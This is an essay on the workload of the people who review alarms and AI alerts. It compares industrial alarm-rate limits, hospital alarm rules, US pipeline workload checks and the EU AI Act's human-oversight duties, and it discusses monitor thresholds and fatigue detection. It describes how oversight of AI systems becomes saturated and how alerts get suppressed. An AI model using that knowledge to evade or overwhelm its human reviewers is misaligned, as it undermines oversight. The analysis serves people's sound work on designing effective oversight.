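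The American standard, ISA-18.2, has similar limits. According to *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* by Hollifield, a consultant who sat on its committee, the standard treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. An operator has to notice the alarm, find the cause, choose an action, carry it out and watch whether it works. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) assumes that this takes ten minutes on average, which gives the limit of one alarm every ten minutes.

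The limit for emergencies allows much less time per alarm. In 2004, five years after EEMUA published the limit, researchers estimated from videos of simulated emergencies that operators took about 49 seconds to handle each alarm. Earlier work on mental workload suggested keeping people busy no more than 80 percent of the time. At that level, each alarm needs about a minute, so an operator could handle ten in ten minutes. The targets in these standards originally came largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. The later study supports one of those targets, but only for emergencies in a refinery.

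Both limits count all alarms, whether true or false. An experiment described by Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, offers some support for counting them all. Alarms appeared every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and people looked for targets that made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of them. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the percentage did not. But at least nine alarms in ten were irrelevant in every condition, so the experiment can't show what happens when most alarms are worth answering.

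### How well plants keep to the limits

Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target of averaging less than one alarm per ten minutes, so it was achievable. No console stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 exceeded 100 at least once. The companies had better data for their better-performing consoles, so typical performance was probably worse. The data are more than twenty years old. They don't cover accidents, so they can't show whether plants that kept to the limits were safer.

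A plant can also meet the average while its operators are sometimes overwhelmed. Hollifield describes a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, which is under 150. But 118 alarms came in one 40-minute burst and 134 in a 30-minute one. If an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes, the two bursts contained 182 more alarms than the operator could handle. They took up about 0.7 percent of the week, so the plant would also have met the standard's target of spending less than 1 percent of the time in such floods, and only a limit on the worst ten minutes would have revealed the problem.

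The standards are not laws, but regulators use them. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE recognizes a related standard, BS EN 62682, as good practice. According to *Intelligent alarming* (2007), an article in the company magazine ABB Review, the EEMUA 191 guide makes clear that operators can't be held accountable for overlooking an alarm if managers failed to reduce the alarm rate to a reasonable level.

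### Hospital alarms without a limit

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, said in 2013 that it had received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. It then adopted a national goal on alarm safety. From January 2014, hospitals had to make this a priority and identify their most important alarms. From January 2016, they also needed policies on issues such as when staff could turn alarms off, who could change the settings and who had to respond.

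These duties could reduce false alarms, because someone has to decide whether each setting makes sense. But the Joint Commission's goal had no maximum number of alarms per nurse and no staffing requirement, so a hospital could follow it without calculating how many alarms each nurse hears. At the 187 audible alarms per bed per day that Drew and colleagues recorded in intensive care, a nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 every ten minutes, more than ISA-18.2 considers manageable for a plant operator. The comparison is unfair in one way, since a nurse can dismiss some alarms with a glance at the patient.

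### Competence, training and support in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

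Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioral scientist Michael Hallsworth argues that the Act does not address whether these people will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or how long they could keep it up. He is right that neither article covers motivation or limits how long a reviewer works, but the words "competence" and "training" do cover skills. Article 14 partly covers attention by naming automation bias. However, it asks only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, and people who know about it may still be too tired or busy to resist it.

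Suppose an employer gives a competent, trained recruiter with full authority 1,000 AI-scored applications to check in an eight-hour day. That leaves about 29 seconds for each. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on whether "support" includes enough time or enough colleagues, and whether anyone can oversee a system effectively at that speed. A regulator could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second, but the articles don't settle either.

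Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to state the computing resources a system needs and how often it needs maintenance. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state how many hours of human review those measures take. A deployer could therefore read the instructions and still not know how many reviewers to hire.

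Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This guards against one careless reviewer but doubles the number of checks, so each reviewer has half as long for each match if the deployer hires nobody new.

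The Act has no specific rule for overloaded reviewers. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk, and a large backlog of unchecked cases might count as such a risk. But someone would first have to notice the backlog and see that it is dangerous.

Regulators still have time to clarify these duties, which now start on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). In a 2025 consultation, the Dutch data protection authority said time pressure can undermine meaningful human intervention in automated decisions. The consultation concerned data protection law, but the same reasoning could apply to "support" in Article 26.

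### When a requirement for oversight makes matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies then legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and, when something goes wrong, blame that reviewer instead of its own decision to use the system.

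In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, professional testers had the authority to block any command but let most of the dangerous ones through, which supports Green's first point. This arrangement would have complied with a policy that required only competence and authority.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed, and submit both arguments to public review. Under such a rule, the agency would need to test reviewers at the workload they would really have.

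Green's argument is weaker against rules that already account for workload. Under EEMUA 191, a human stays in charge of the plant but managers are responsible for an excessive alarm rate, whereas Green worries that the person at the screen gets the blame. His criticism is best read as an objection to requiring oversight without evidence that it works. Even poor oversight may also be better than none, particularly if the agency would use the algorithm either way.

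### Promises from AI developers

AI companies' guidance has a similar gap. Mitchell and colleagues found that Anthropic stresses giving users control, while Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division describe what human reviewers should do but not how people behave over long sessions. OpenAI plans to pause an agent when nobody can clear an alert within 30 minutes. This is closer to a rule for overload, but the plan includes no estimate of how many people the company needs on call.

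*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene among the ways groups of AI agents can fail. It offers a framework for organizations and policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

### Publishing the amount of review a system needs

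A proposal called READY would fill the gap in the provider's instructions by reporting how much human review a system needs to reach a target reliability. In the earlier example, a monitor covers 10,000 agent actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, finding half of the dangerous actions takes about 230 checks a day, and finding 90 percent takes about 2,370. A company whose only reviewer can do 200 checks a day would know before buying the monitor that it couldn't reach either target.

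Such figures would need to be reported with the conditions under which they were measured. A developer that tested its monitor where dangers were common would report far fewer checks per danger found than a customer would need where dangers were rare. Tired reviewers would also miss some of the dangers sent to them.

Other proposals limit the reviewer's workload directly. Hallsworth suggests recommending limits on how many AI systems one person supervises, and perhaps setting aside some time each day without AI oversight. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue. Productivity seemed to fall once people used four or more AI tools at once. People who use that many tools may have jobs that are more demanding in other ways, so the study is a weak basis for a legal limit of three.

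Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that divide high-stakes work among several people. They would also remove productivity targets that reward reviewers for approving quickly. These measures work even when reviewers don't realize that their attention has slipped.

### Measuring overload

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting shorter with no change in the approval rate, or reviewers disagreeing with the AI less and less. Both signs are ambiguous, since a reviewer may also get faster through practice or disagree less because the AI has improved.

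Planted errors are more direct evidence, because the employer knows the right answer. A reviewer who misses one could be told to take a break, change tasks or retrain. But this test has false alarms too. Suppose a fresh reviewer misses 10 percent of planted errors and a tired one misses 40 percent, and the employer plants five per shift and orders a break after two misses. About 8 percent of fresh reviewers would be sent on a break, and about a third of tired ones would keep working. Planting more errors would make the test more accurate but would also take up more of the reviewers' attention, which the test is meant to protect.

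Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the employer tracks their review times could also leave a case open while they do something else. The recorded times would then look adequate even if the checking had not improved.

### The case against fixed numbers

Alarms differ too much for one limit to suit them all. Hollifield compares an overfull tank with a stopped pump. The tank has three pipes in and three out, so the operator has to study the flow through each before acting, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. The pump needs a restart or a switch to the spare, and an operator could handle several such alarms in ten minutes. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, adds that how many alarms are too many also depends on the urgency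 of the response and the operator's experience. AI alerts vary even more, from a permission prompt that takes seconds to a vulnerability report that takes a day. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate its table of limits.

Copying the refinery limit could even reduce safety. One alert every ten minutes comes to 48 in an eight-hour day. In the example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would find 2.7 dangers a day if the threshold were strict enough to produce only 48 alerts, but could find 4.7 by doing the 200 checks they have time for.

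A limit also gives managers a reason to suppress alerts, and some suppression does no harm. Slaugenhaupt notes that when an air compressor fails, a dozen machines that depend on it may each raise an alarm, and operators who already know about the compressor don't need those alarms. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 badly configured alarms commonly produce 60 to 80 percent of a plant's alarm activations, so a plant far above the limit can often eliminate many activations without losing useful information.

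Once that junk is gone, further cuts are more dangerous. A plant could lower its operators' alarm count by sending warnings about failing sensors to the maintenance department instead. Slaugenhaupt points out that if one of those sensors monitors something critical, the operators may not hear about the failure until the process is already in trouble. An AI deployer under a quota could similarly lower its count by raising the alert threshold, and the resulting misses would not appear in its alert statistics. Regulators could partly guard against this by also counting suppressed alerts. The IChemE Safety Centre's measures include the number of "shelved" alarms, which operators have temporarily silenced.

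A cap on alerts also doesn't help reviewers who stop paying attention because a system is so reliable, a problem Hallsworth raises too. These reviewers could receive far fewer alerts than the cap allows and still miss an important one.

### Requiring enough time without setting a number

US pipeline law requires regular checks on the workload of controllers, the people who run oil and gas pipelines from control rooms, rather than setting a fixed limit. Under the federal rule for hazardous liquid pipelines, published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, companies must check each controller's workload at least once a calendar year, with no more than 15 months between checks. The checks are meant to ensure that controllers "have sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms", and companies must fix any deficiencies they find. These duties took effect in August 2012,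 according to PHMSA's *Control Room Management*, a page by the US pipeline safety agency, and separate duties to reduce controllers' fatigue took effect the same year.

The pipeline rule covers all of a controller's work, so it is closer to an attention budget than a count of alarms is. It also lets a company respond by hiring people instead of suppressing alarms. Its weakness is that "sufficient time" is a matter of judgment, and the company is the first to judge whether its own controllers have it.

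A similar sentence in the EU AI Act would require the employer with 1,000 applications a day to show that 29 seconds is long enough. But a yearly check would be too infrequent for many AI systems. The surge in security reports to Log4j raised the monthly rate roughly ninefold. If the volunteers had measured their workload just before the surge, a rule like this would have let them wait another 15 months before measuring it again.
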